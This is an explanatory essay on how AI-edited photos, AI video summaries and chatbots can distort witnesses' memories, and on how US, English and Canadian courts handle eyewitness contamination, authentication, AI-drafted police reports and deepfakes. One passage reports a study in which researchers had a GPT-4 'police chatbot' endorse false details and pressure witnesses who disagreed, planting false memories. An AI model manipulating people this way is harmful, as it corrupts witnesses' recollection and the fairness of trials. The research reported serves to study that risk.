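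Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute the change to suggestive identification procedures and to further information from the police. Months after the verdict, new evidence pointed to another man, and the victim realized her mistake. The court cleared Titus, but the case had ruined him financially and emotionally. He died at 35, shortly before a court was due to hear his lawsuit against the police.

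Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield demonstrated part of this process in a 1998 experiment. They showed people security footage of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. Everyone picked someone, and the experimenters told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Those people later remembered being more certain when they chose, and having a better view of the gunman, than people who received no feedback. So a witness who is asked at trial how sure they were when they made the identification may give an honest but wrong answer, and only a record made at the time can settle the question.

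Titus's case illustrates well how a witness's confidence can grow between an identification and a trial. It doesn't illustrate the danger from AI as well, because the influence came from the police, but an altered picture could have a similar effect if it seemed to confirm what a hesitant witness half remembered.

### A wrong road sign in an AI summary

Two experiments with AI resemble what happens to witnesses more closely than the MIT photo study does, although neither used altered images. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), the more recent of the two, tested whether a faulty AI summary of a video changes what viewers remember. The authors work at Georgetown University and the University of Washington, and the AIES conference on AI and ethics accepted a shorter version of the paper for its October 2026 meeting in Malmö.

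The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to describe two 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Each model described each clip five times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and 19 never mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian. These alarming figures can't serve as an error rate for the systems that people use now, because they come from two cartoonish clips and a single prompt, and Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025.

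In the memory experiment, 331 people completed two sessions, and the researchers analyzed data from the 328 who remained after attention checks. In the first session, each person watched one of the two nearly identical clips, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions, including one about which sign they had seen in the video.

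People answered the question about the sign correctly 83.6% of the time when their summary named the correct sign, but only 44.8% of the time when it named the other one. Who they thought had written the summary made little difference. According to Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian account of the study, 46.3% of misled participants answered correctly when the researchers credited the summary to AI, and 43.4% when they credited it to a professional transcriber. Trust in AI and frequent use of chatbots had no significant effect either.

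Misled participants still remembered much of the video. Across all participants, average accuracy on the other 11 questions was 91.4%, and 96.6% correctly remembered that the accident happened in daylight, a detail the summaries did not mention.

The researchers themselves added the wrong sign to a ChatGPT summary so that the two groups would read nearly the same text. The experiment therefore shows how one particular error affects readers, but not how often real AI errors have that effect. The most common error in the first part of the study was leaving things out, and it is unknown whether a summary that omits the collision makes people less likely to remember it. A viewer who saw a car knock somebody down might conclude that the summary was bad.

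The test also has the weakness that McCloskey and Zaragoza identified in 1985, since someone who never noticed the sign could pick the one in the summary. The groups differed by 39 points, but as in the MIT photo experiment, that gap combines the harm from wrong information with the help from a reminder of the right answer.

The 44.8% is the more useful number for a court. There were two possible answers, so people who knew nothing about the sign and guessed would be right about half the time. A day or two after watching the accident, the misled group as a whole was no more accurate than that.

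In policing, the summary may well be a report that an officer has to check. According to SmarterArticles, officers in several US states already file reports that software drafts from body-camera audio. Eiger told Neuroscience News that police departments may be using video summaries "without rigorous testing". Officers who were at the scene are supposed to catch the software's errors, but if reading the draft changes what they remember, they may approve an error they would otherwise have noticed.

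A group led by Emily Spearing at the University of Western Australia has tested something closer to this. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), they gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. According to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, errors in such a report could distort people's memory and view of the incident, although two safeguards gave partial protection. But these participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who had been present would have much more information about it.

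### A chatbot that interviewed witnesses

The MIT team's own study of witnesses is older. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people two and a half minutes of silent security footage of an armed robbery at a supermarket. The participants played a short game of Pac-Man, and the researchers then divided them into four groups of 50. One group had no interview, one answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form, one answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and one talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on their answers.

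Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Participants later rated statements about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and the researchers counted any rating that leaned toward yes on one of the five false details as a false memory. All but six participants answered the same questions again a week later.

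| Interview | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Written form | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

On the same day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as no interview. Chan and colleagues write in one place that 36.4% of users were misled, but the figure is a share of answers, as in the photo experiment.

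The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead. They told participants it was a police chatbot and instructed it to describe false answers as consistent with the evidence and to tell people who disagreed that their answer did not match what most people had said. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported seeing one. A detective who behaved this way would also contaminate witnesses' memories, and the experiment did not include a human interviewer for comparison.

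The scripted chatbot, which asked the same leading questions without comment, did not differ significantly from the written form. The chat format itself therefore seems to have mattered little, and GPT-4's feedback probably caused the additional errors. An AI interviewer doesn't have to work this way. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), people who had watched a robbery video wrote their statements with help from either an ordinary GPT model or one that followed an eyewitness protocol.

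The follow-up is the most useful part for a court, because witnesses often speak to the police again after a week or more. The false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot did not fade, but errors in the control group nearly doubled, so the ratio between the two groups fell from 3.4 to 1.8. Some control participants had probably forgotten parts of the video. The first memory test, though meant only to measure memory, may also have planted some false details. It asked about things like a robber's tattoo, and a week later a person might remember the tattoo but not where the idea came from.

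Chan and colleagues also report that people who talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group. This result is unreliable because the control group's average confidence was 0.475, even though every false memory was scored from 1 to 3. An average below 1 is possible only if the team entered a zero for people who had no false memories. The same flaw may affect the confidence averages in the photo experiment.

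In the MIT team's third experiment, 180 people read an article and then saw a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The MIT Media Lab reports that a misleading summary increased false memories and that a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. The two chatbot studies suggest that a conversation that keeps confirming a false detail is more likely to distort memory than encountering the detail once. Discussing an altered photograph with friends who accept it could have a similar effect, though neither study tested that.

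### When confidence is informative

Witnesses who identify a suspect with high confidence are usually right if the lineup follows good practice, according to a 2017 review by John Wixted and Gary Wells. In the experiments they reviewed, the accuracy of these identifications was above 90%. Good practice means that the lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and that the officer in charge doesn't know which person that is. The witness is told that the culprit may not be there, and the officer records how confident the witness is as soon as the witness chooses somebody. Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses, and many psychologists had long thought this was a mistake. Wixted and Wells argued that the psychologists' view was too sweeping.

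The most important condition here is that nothing has contaminated the memory before the first test. By the time of a trial, a witness may have heard that the police made an arrest, seen the defendant's face on the news, and repeated the story a dozen times. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the trials of 161 people whom witnesses had misidentified and DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of those trials, the witness said they had not been certain at first. Titus's accuser was also hesitant at first. If the police had treated that hesitation as a warning, he might never have stood trial.

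The MIT photo experiment provides weak evidence that altered images make confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. Average confidence in correct answers, estimated from the researchers' combined scores, was roughly 5.3 to 5.4 out of 7 in every group. People in the control group were less confident in their wrong answers, so their confidence gave a listener some indication of whether they were right. Among those who saw videos of edited photographs, that difference disappeared. The control group's average may be too low, in which case the contrast between the groups would be smaller. But the direction is what Wixted and Wells would expect if confidence becomes less informative once misleading information has reached the witness.

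The MIT findings give little reason to doubt a confident statement that a witness gave before seeing any altered picture. If a witness at a fair told an officer that three men were standing by a stall, nothing he later saw on his phone can change the officer's notes. The findings give much more reason to doubt a confident account that first appears months afterward. Statements made between these extremes are harder to judge, because people take out their phones within minutes. Even a statement from the same evening is not free of contamination if the witness spent the afternoon scrolling through edited pictures of the event.

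Loftus, Garrett and two colleagues have warned courts against relying too heavily on even a witness's early confidence, because police often depart from good practice and some witnesses who were certain from the start were wrong. Loftus and Garrett also joined Wixted and Wells in a 2021 paper urging the police to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. The two positions are compatible, because a first test can be the best evidence a witness will ever give and still not be enough to convict on by itself. This research is mainly about recognizing faces, so the same accuracy rates may not hold for memories of whether a bystander stood near a stall.

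### Questioning a witness who has a phone

The most practical step is for the police to record a witness's account before the witness looks at any images, including their own. An officer can ask the husband to describe the street in his own words, write down how sure he is of each important point, and only then ask to see his photographs. If his account and the photographs conflict, the officer can investigate why. If the husband looks at the photographs first, his statement will probably agree with them, and the officer may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

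Giving an early account is less certain to protect the memory itself. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues found in 2012 that people who filled in a detailed recall form soon after an event were better able to resist misleading information later. But in 2009, using a different procedure, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that people who had just answered questions about a film were more likely to adopt false details from a later account than people who had not been questioned. There is reason to record an early statement either way, because the recording stays the same even if the memory changes.

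Officers should also ask what the witness has seen since the event. They can start with "Have you looked at any pictures of this?", but a witness may not think to mention images from a relative's group chat. More specific questions would cover photographs on the witness's phone, posts and videos online, news coverage, and anything an AI tool wrote or said about the event. The officer should note who sent each item and when the witness saw it. Because a witness often won't know that a picture has been edited, the officer should also keep a copy so that somebody else can compare it with the original later.

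The MIT chatbot study is a reason to avoid leading questions, whoever asks them. An interviewer can ask "What could you see near the stall?" instead of "Was the sidewalk empty?", which suggests an answer. Interviewers should accept "I don't know" without encouraging witnesses to try harder, and shouldn't tell them that an answer fits the evidence. This advice is old, but it matters more when a witness has seen an altered picture, because a leading question that matches the picture gives the witness a second reason to believe the picture.

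By the same principle, an officer whose department uses AI to draft reports would write down what they remember before reading the draft. Police departments have argued for years about a similar question, whether officers should watch their body-camera footage before describing an incident. Watching first makes reports more complete and avoids contradictions with the video, but it also makes it harder to find out what the officer knew at the time, which can decide whether a use of force was justified. A draft with mistakes is worse than footage because it can also make the report less accurate.

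Each of these steps is hard to follow in some cases. An officer chasing a suspect may need to show a picture to everyone on the street immediately, and a witness who comes forward after a public appeal has usually already seen the picture. In such cases the police can at least record which version they showed, and to whom.

### What courts do about contamination

The US Constitution offers a defendant little help if the police didn't cause the contamination of a witness's memory. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), an officer asked a woman to describe a man she had seen breaking into cars. She pointed out of her window at Barion Perry, who was standing in the parking lot next to another officer. Perry argued that a judge should have examined whether her identification was reliable before letting the jury hear it. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that due process requires such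 screening only when the police have arranged unnecessarily suggestive circumstances.

The Court pointed to other protections. Defense lawyers can cross-examine the witness, some states allow experts to testify about memory, judges can instruct juries to be careful, and the rules of evidence let a judge exclude testimony that is much more prejudicial than useful. These protections work best if the defense knows about the altered picture. A lawyer who doesn't know about it can't cross-examine anyone on it, and the witness may not know that it was altered.

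States can go further, as New Jersey did in *State v. Henderson* (2011), when its Supreme Court revised the rules on eyewitness identification in light of psychological research. A defendant who has some evidence of suggestive police conduct can get a hearing at which the judge considers everything that might have affected the identification, including the lighting, the witness's stress and the time that had passed. The court also called for fuller jury instructions, and told police to ask witnesses whether they had discussed the identification with anyone and to record the answer.

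A companion case, *State v. Chen*, is closer to the problem of images on a phone. After a woman attacked the victim in her home, the victim's husband thought the description resembled his former girlfriend. He showed his wife photographs from the former girlfriend's website, and his wife identified her as the attacker. The police had no part in this, but the court held that a judge should still hold a hearing if the circumstances were highly suggestive, a stricter test than the one for police conduct. The photographs in *Chen* were genuine, but a defendant could make the same argument about an altered picture that a relative had sent to a witness.

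England and Wales rely more on warnings to the jury and on police procedure. Under *R v Turnbull* (1977), when a case depends substantially on a disputed identification, the judge must warn the jury that a convincing witness can be mistaken, and must stop the case if the identification is poor and nothing else supports it. The warning applies even if the police did nothing wrong. The police code on identification also requires officers to ask witnesses, after an identification procedure, whether they have seen any image or description connected with the offense in the media or on a social networking site, and to record the reply. This question suits a witness with a phone better than New Jersey's question about conversations, but a witness who has already picked someone out may not want to admit that a post influenced them.

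All these rules mainly cover identifying a person. The husband who now remembers an empty sidewalk has identified nobody, so he would probably testify without a special hearing or warning in any of these courts. The jury would learn about the missing men only if somebody had kept the original photograph or had asked him what he looked at before giving his statement.

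## Photographs and written records as evidence

The edited picture of the street fair can also go directly to a jury as an exhibit. Suppose prosecutors charge the man who ran the next stall with the robbery, and his defense is that strangers nearby did it. The prosecutors offer the photograph because it shows an empty sidewalk. They must first authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 governs this step in US federal courts, and most states have a similar rule.

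### How a photograph gets in front of a jury

Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the photograph genuine, so a judge who doubts it may still have to admit it. The other side can then challenge the photograph, and the jurors decide how much to trust it.

Lawyers usually meet the requirement with a witness. Someone who was at the fair testifies that the picture fairly and accurately shows the street that afternoon. The witness doesn't need to have taken the picture or know how the camera works, so the husband could do this in half a minute.

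The other usual route is evidence about how the picture was made. The Federal Rules of Evidence (2011) let a party describe "a process or system" and show that it produces an accurate result. Lawyers need this route when nobody saw the scene, as with security footage of an empty shop. An employee can explain where the camera was, whether its clock was right and how the file was copied. Critics object that the wording confuses whether an item is genuine with whether the process behind it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to see what would happen if rulemakers abolished this route.

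What a party has to show about a picture depends on what the party claims the picture is. The edited picture is authentic as "the photo my wife sent me on Saturday" and misleads only when somebody offers it as a record of who was near the stall.

The Federal Rules of Evidence may not keep out an edited photograph, even though the group of rules beginning with *Rule 1001* requires an original "to prove its content". That requirement generally doesn't apply when a witness simply adopts a picture as an illustration of what they saw, which is how courts admit most photographs. The legal definition of "original" also includes a printout that accurately reflects a digital file, so a faithful print of the edited file may qualify even if an earlier version is still on the phone.

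### When the witness has studied the picture

A witness who vouches for a photograph is supposed to compare it with an independent memory of the scene. The false-memory findings suggest a way for that comparison to fail:

1. The husband looked at the edited picture before he testified.
2. The picture changed what he remembers about the point in dispute, the people on the sidewalk.
3. In court he compares the picture with that changed memory, finds that they agree, and calls the picture accurate.
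4. The jury treats the picture and his memory as two sources that support each other.

If all of this is true, his testimony about the three men comes from the picture and so adds no evidence beyond it.

The first step is almost always true, because lawyers show witnesses the exhibits before trial. The MIT experiment bears on the second step but only partly supports it. It showed that edited pictures can change people's answers, but only about strangers' photographs that they had seen for a few seconds. No experiment has asked people who attended an event to vouch for an edited picture of it. The third step is plausible but untested, and the fourth will depend on the lawyers and the judge.

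Made-up figures show how much could be at stake. Suppose a witness who has never seen the picture before would call it accurate 95% of the time if it were unedited and 40% of the time if it were edited. For a juror who starts out thinking the two equally likely, the witness's approval raises the chance that the picture is unedited from 50% to 70%. Now suppose the witness has been looking at the picture for a year and would call an edited version accurate 80% of the time. The same approval, which sounds just as sincere, then raises the chance to only 54%.

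No court or scholar appears to have made the argument in this form. The closest official statement is a draft note on deepfakes by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. The committee warns that a person with knowledge of an event "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is not. This describes a witness who fails to spot a fake, but not one whose memory has changed to match it. The difference matters for cross-examination because only a witness with an intact memory could recall the men when a lawyer asks about them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also come close to the argument by tracing how an edited picture could lead to false testimony, but they do not discuss what happens when the witness then authenticates the picture.

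A trial lawyer could fairly reply that this problem is not unique to AI. Witnesses have always looked at photographs before testifying, and an unedited picture from a misleading angle could also shape a memory. The law already addresses part of the problem. When a witness uses a document to refresh their memory, Rule 612 can entitle the other side to see it and ask about it. The defense in the robbery case could ask the husband which pictures he had looked at and when. The jury would then learn of the problem without the picture being excluded. That is probably the right result in most cases, because a witness with a partly contaminated memory can still be right about the street, the stall and the weather.

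### Three photographs

How serious the problem is depends on what the software did to the picture.

| Photograph | A witness vouches for it | Evidence about the process | What could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened automatically by the phone | Reliable for most purposes | Reliable for most purposes | Other pictures of the same scene |
| Three men removed afterward | Can succeed even though the picture is wrong | Fails once the court knows about the edit | The version saved before the edit |
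| Enlarged face with details supplied by AI | Can succeed, and deserves the least trust | Fails unless someone has validated the software for this use | The unenhanced image, though it may show too little |

It hardly matters that the witness has already seen the sharpened picture, because the sharpening didn't change who was there. Courts couldn't function if every phone photograph needed an engineer to explain it. That changes if the case depends on a small detail that the software had to guess, such as one character on a distant license plate. Few witnesses remember a license plate, so a witness who calls the plate accurate is probably reading it off the picture.

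The picture with the men removed is the best example for the argument. Whether the mistake is discovered depends on which witness the prosecutors call. If the wife remembers editing the picture, she can't honestly call it accurate, but her husband can. Rule 901 doesn't require prosecutors to call the person who took the photograph, and they may not know that the couple would answer differently.

The enlarged face is the most dangerous of the three. If a witness studies it and later picks a similar man out of a lineup, the jury will see an image and an identification that match, although both may rest on features that the software added. A court can reduce this risk by ruling on whether the image is admissible before any witness sees it.

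### *Puloka* and a later case

In *State v. Puloka*, a judge in King County, Washington, refused to admit a video that AI software had enhanced. Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a 2021 shooting that killed three people outside a bar near Seattle, and he claimed self-defense. A bystander had filmed part of the confrontation on a phone, and the defense wanted to show the jury a version that an expert had sharpened with a commercial AI program. The expert's background was in creative video production, not forensics.

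A forensic analyst for the prosecution testified that the enhanced version contained about sixteen times as many pixels as the recording. The program had to estimate what belonged in the added pixels. In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version because Washington requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field, and forensic video analysts did not generally accept this one. He added that admitting it would lead to "a muddling of eyewitness testimony". He did not develop the point, but it is closely related to the worry about memory, since several people had seen the shooting and might have testified with the enhanced version in mind.

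The ruling applied only to the enhanced version, not to the original recording. It came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. A federal judge would ask whether the method was reliable, with general acceptance as only one consideration, and might admit a recording enhanced with properly tested software. In this case, a strict approach to AI evidence worked against a defendant, though people tend to imagine the police using a doctored picture against a suspect.

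A better-known ruling since then concerned fabrication rather than enhancement. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded in September 2025 that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video testimony, and she dismissed their case. The speaker's flat voice and repetitive expressions had made her suspicious. A judge would have much less to notice in an image edited only to remove three men from the background.

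### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Neither of the two federal proposals on AI evidence is in force. The first, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a match from facial recognition software. If the same output from a person would count as expert opinion, it would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule almost certainly wouldn't cover a routine phone photograph, but it could cover an AI-enhanced face, because a person who sketched the missing features by hand would be giving an opinion about them.

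The draft was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Baker Botts, a law firm, counts more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The advisory committee therefore rewrote the rule in May 2026 to refer to artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. It then decided to have specialists examine the new version before sending it out for comment.

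The second proposal, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes. A party who says that AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough at this stage. That would do much to solve the problem of the husband's testimony, although the committee had a different reason for it.

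But the defense would have to find something wrong with the picture first. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes warning signs that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed adding to the note. They include inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing native file, and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item. The last sign would apply to many phone owners, so it can't mean much by itself. A missing native file is more useful. If the prosecutors could produce only the copy the husband received in a message, the defense would have a reason to ask for the one on his wife's phone.

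The committee has held back mainly because it has seen so few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges in January 2026. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that only 15 of the 931 respondents had faced a deepfake challenge. The low number is a good reason for caution about a new rule, but the survey could count only fakes that someone noticed and disputed. It also left out state courts, which hear most criminal and family cases. Brinsa mentions a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. The committee learned of it only because a judge remembered it while answering the survey. Nobody has established that AI produced those recordings.

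There is also a case for leaving Rule 901 unchanged. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (2020) describes its standards as flexible by design, and courts have applied them to emails, texts and websites without a special rule for each. Judges can also use their existing powers to act early. Dalal, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in Court*, discuss how to do this in national security cases, and their team includes two federal judges, one of them retired.

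The advisory committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The committee wants a finished text on deepfakes that it can bring out quickly if cases multiply. But a new rule needs public comment and then approval from several bodies, including the Supreme Court, so even a draft released for comment in 2027 would probably not take effect before December 2029.

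States can move faster. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is authentic. A prosecutor there could have to ask the husband where his picture came from. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed versions of Rules 707 and 901 as in draft that January.

Canada has taken a lighter approach that leaves the rules of evidence unchanged. On 20 October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council published guidance for judges on evaluating digital media (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). It includes separate checklists for evidence that a party admits is AI-made and evidence presented as real. Judges can use the guidance immediately, and the council can revise it when the technology changes.

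### Reports that an officer signs but did not write

Written records raise a similar difficulty. A police report is supposed to record what the officer saw and did, and it is often the first full account of an incident. Since 2024, Axon, which sells body cameras, has offered Draft One, a program that drafts these reports. The original version turned the camera's audio into a narrative and left blanks for the officer to fill in. The officer then edited and signed the report.

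Software that drafts police reports from recordings can introduce an error that an officer later repeats in testimony. Suppose a bystander says on the recording that the suspect "had something in his hand," and the software writes that he held a knife. The officer, who saw the hand only briefly, reads the draft an hour later, finds it well written and mostly right, and signs it. A prosecutor relies on the report to file charges. Eight months later, the officer rereads it before trial, pictures the knife, and testifies to it. The officer might have believed there was a knife since first reading the draft, or might have come to remember one only later.

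The experiments on AI summaries make the first part of this plausible, although none of them studied officers who had been at the scene. Officers also have an advantage over the participants, because checking the draft is part of their job and a mistake could lead to an embarrassing cross-examination.

Obvious errors in AI-drafted police reports are less of a concern than plausible errors and omissions. During a trial of report-writing software in Heber City, Utah, one draft had an officer turning into a frog, because the body camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. No officer will come to remember that, but an officer might come to remember a knife that a draft mentioned by mistake. Omissions are also hard to catch. A program that works from audio has no record of what the officer saw but didn't mention aloud, and an officer who is reading for mistakes may not notice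 what is missing.

In a federal criminal trial, the rules of evidence rely heavily on the officer's own memory. Prosecutors generally can't offer a police report in place of the officer's testimony about what they saw. If the officer has forgotten the incident, a lawyer may read the report aloud under an exception for recorded recollections. The exception requires that the witness made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh, and that the record accurately reflects what the witness knew. An officer who signs an AI draft the same evening meets the first requirement, but it is much harder to establish that the draft reflects what the officer knew rather than only what the officer accepted.

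In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, where the *Puloka* case was heard, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI for the time being. As an example of the risk, it cited a draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

California chose disclosure instead. Under SB 524, in force since January 2026, police agencies must have a policy that covers every official report written wholly or partly with AI:

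- The report must state that AI helped to write it and name the program.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep a record of who used the program and which footage or audio it worked from.

Utah passed a simpler law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification but has no similar rule on keeping drafts.

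The draft is the most valuable of these records because without it, nobody can tell whether the knife came from the officer or the software. A defense lawyer who can compare the draft with the footage and the signed report can see that the knife first appeared in the software's text and that nobody on the recording mentioned one. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025, it found that the program did not save its first drafts. An Axon product manager had explained that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

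Even so, the three records can't show what the officer remembered before reading the draft. The officer might have seen a knife and recognized that the draft was right. The signature doesn't help either, because an officer whose memory has shifted will sign in good faith. Only a note or recording the officer made beforehand would settle it, and SB 524 doesn't require one. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. That is fair to the officer, who didn't write it, but it may make the draft harder to use in cross-examination.

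Body-camera summaries need the same care even if no one signs them. A supervisor might use one to decide whether a use of force needs investigation, or a prosecutor might read one instead of an hour of footage. Neither was there, so the summary can't distort their memory of the incident, and both can check the video. The summary endangers memory when someone gives it to an officer or a civilian who will later testify. California's rules apply to official reports, so they could easily fail to cover a summary that never becomes part of one.

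### When real evidence is dismissed as fake

Public awareness of AI fakes also helps people who want to deny something real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made recorded remarks about the company's self-driving software, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath.

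Federal courts already have ways to deal with such claims. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a ruling that kept the defense from showing the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured. The 2026 survey of judges is consistent with these rulings. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, an objection that consists only of the word "deepfake" will fail in most federal courtrooms.

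Judges elsewhere may give general doubts more weight. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* reports that an Ontario judge in *R v Medow* took judicial notice of the "widespread proliferation" of deepfakes, meaning he accepted it as a fact without requiring proof. Deepfakes are widespread, but that doesn't make any particular photograph more likely to be false than another.

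Lawyers could misuse the memory research in the same way. A defense lawyer might tell a jury that AI pictures double false memories and that the witness owns a phone, and let the jurors infer that the witness's memory is unreliable. The principle from *Peterson* should apply too. The lawyer ought to identify a picture that the witness saw, an edit that bears on the disputed point, and some reason to think the witness saw it before giving an account. The research is worth hearing when those facts exist, but without them it could be used to cast doubt on nearly any witness.

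A higher standard for authenticity can also disadvantage people who have genuine evidence but can't document its history. A tenant with genuine photographs of a flooded apartment may have deleted the native files and be unable to pay a forensic expert, while a landlord with a security system and contracted secure storage can prove the history of every clip. Brinsa argues that proof will increasingly depend on whoever holds a file's history. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) protects the tenant to some degree, because the landlord would need real evidence before the tenant had to prove anything further.

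### Detection software in evidence systems

Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect too much of the software when they propose building AI detection into courtroom and body-camera systems. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said at the Boston meeting that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. That is a prediction, and she has an interest in the alternative, provenance systems, because she works on them. But Hany Farid, who has spent much of his career building detection tools, says that deepfakes now get past tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

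Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if few of the pictures it checked had been altered. Suppose a court system scans 10,000 photographs, of which 100 contain an edit that matters. A detector that catches 90% of those edits and wrongly flags 5% of the other pictures would raise 585 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 15%, would be correct. It would also pass ten altered pictures, which people might then trust more than if nobody had scanned them.

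Phones often use AI to sharpen photographs or reduce noise, which has no bearing on whether three men stood by the stall. Whether AI changed a picture is therefore the wrong question, and an automatic ban on AI-altered pictures would exclude useful ones along with misleading ones. An AI detector's result is itself AI output, so under the proposed Rule 707 the party relying on it would ordinarily need an expert to explain it.

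Detection makes more sense as a prompt for further questions. A warning could lead a lawyer to ask for the native file, look for other pictures of the scene, or find out who edited the photograph. People without lawyers would need help with this. According to Canadian Lawyer, Maura Grossman, one of Dalal's co-authors, co-directs a project that is building a free, open-source framework to help judges and self-represented litigants assess whether someone has manipulated an image, recording or document. For body cameras, a signed file history that starts inside the camera would be better than a guess made months later, because the police control the device from the moment it records.

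## Whether labels and warnings protect memory

A judge who doubts a photograph can ask for the native file, but someone scrolling through wedding pictures seldom checks them. Most proposals for protecting ordinary viewers therefore rely on labels, which some laws now require, but a label protects memory only if the viewer does more than read it.

If the edited picture of the bride is labeled "Edited with AI," a guest who reads the label knows that something was changed. If it is labeled "Smile added," she also knows what to distrust. But to keep remembering the bride's neutral face, she still has to compare the picture with her memory of the ceremony. She may believe the label and never do this because she is looking at the dress or deciding whether to order a print. If she never noticed the bride's expression that day, she has no memory to compare with the picture, and she can't learn from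 "Edited with AI" that the smile was added.

Much of the research on AI labels measures only whether people recognize an image as artificial or believe what it seems to show. In *From AI labels to trust*, people who saw an AI label judged videos less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on how much they trusted the videos or intended to share them. If recognizing a fake doesn't reliably change even how much people trust it, it may not protect their memory either.

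### The label in the MIT experiment

Pataranutaporn and colleagues included a label partly to test whether disclosing edits affects accuracy. They conclude from the errors that passive labels may not be enough, because people may absorb a plausible picture even when they know it was edited.

No group saw edited photographs without a label, so the experiment can't show whether the label prevented many errors or none. People who saw labelled edited stills got an average of 3.77 out of 12 questions wrong. Without the label, they might have averaged five wrong answers, or the same 3.77.

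The label may even have misled some people in the control group, who saw unedited pictures. A participant who correctly remembered a bride with a neutral expression could have suspected that the filter had removed a smile. Such errors would have raised the control group's error rate and made the effect of editing look smaller.

The label was also poor. The researchers give its wording as "enhanced image" in one place and "AI-enhanced image" in another, and "enhanced" suggests better color more than a new facial expression. Half of the second set was unaltered even in the groups that saw edits, so participants couldn't tell from the label which pictures to distrust, and nobody described the changes. Participants also expected to give feedback on a filter, which may have led some to compare the two sets closely, but others probably just considered whether the new pictures looked good.

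The researchers propose making labels more conspicuous, asking viewers to consider whether a picture is accurate, and repeating the reminder while they look. They did not test these measures. They cite research in which prompts to think about accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation, but a person can decide not to share a picture and still misremember the event.

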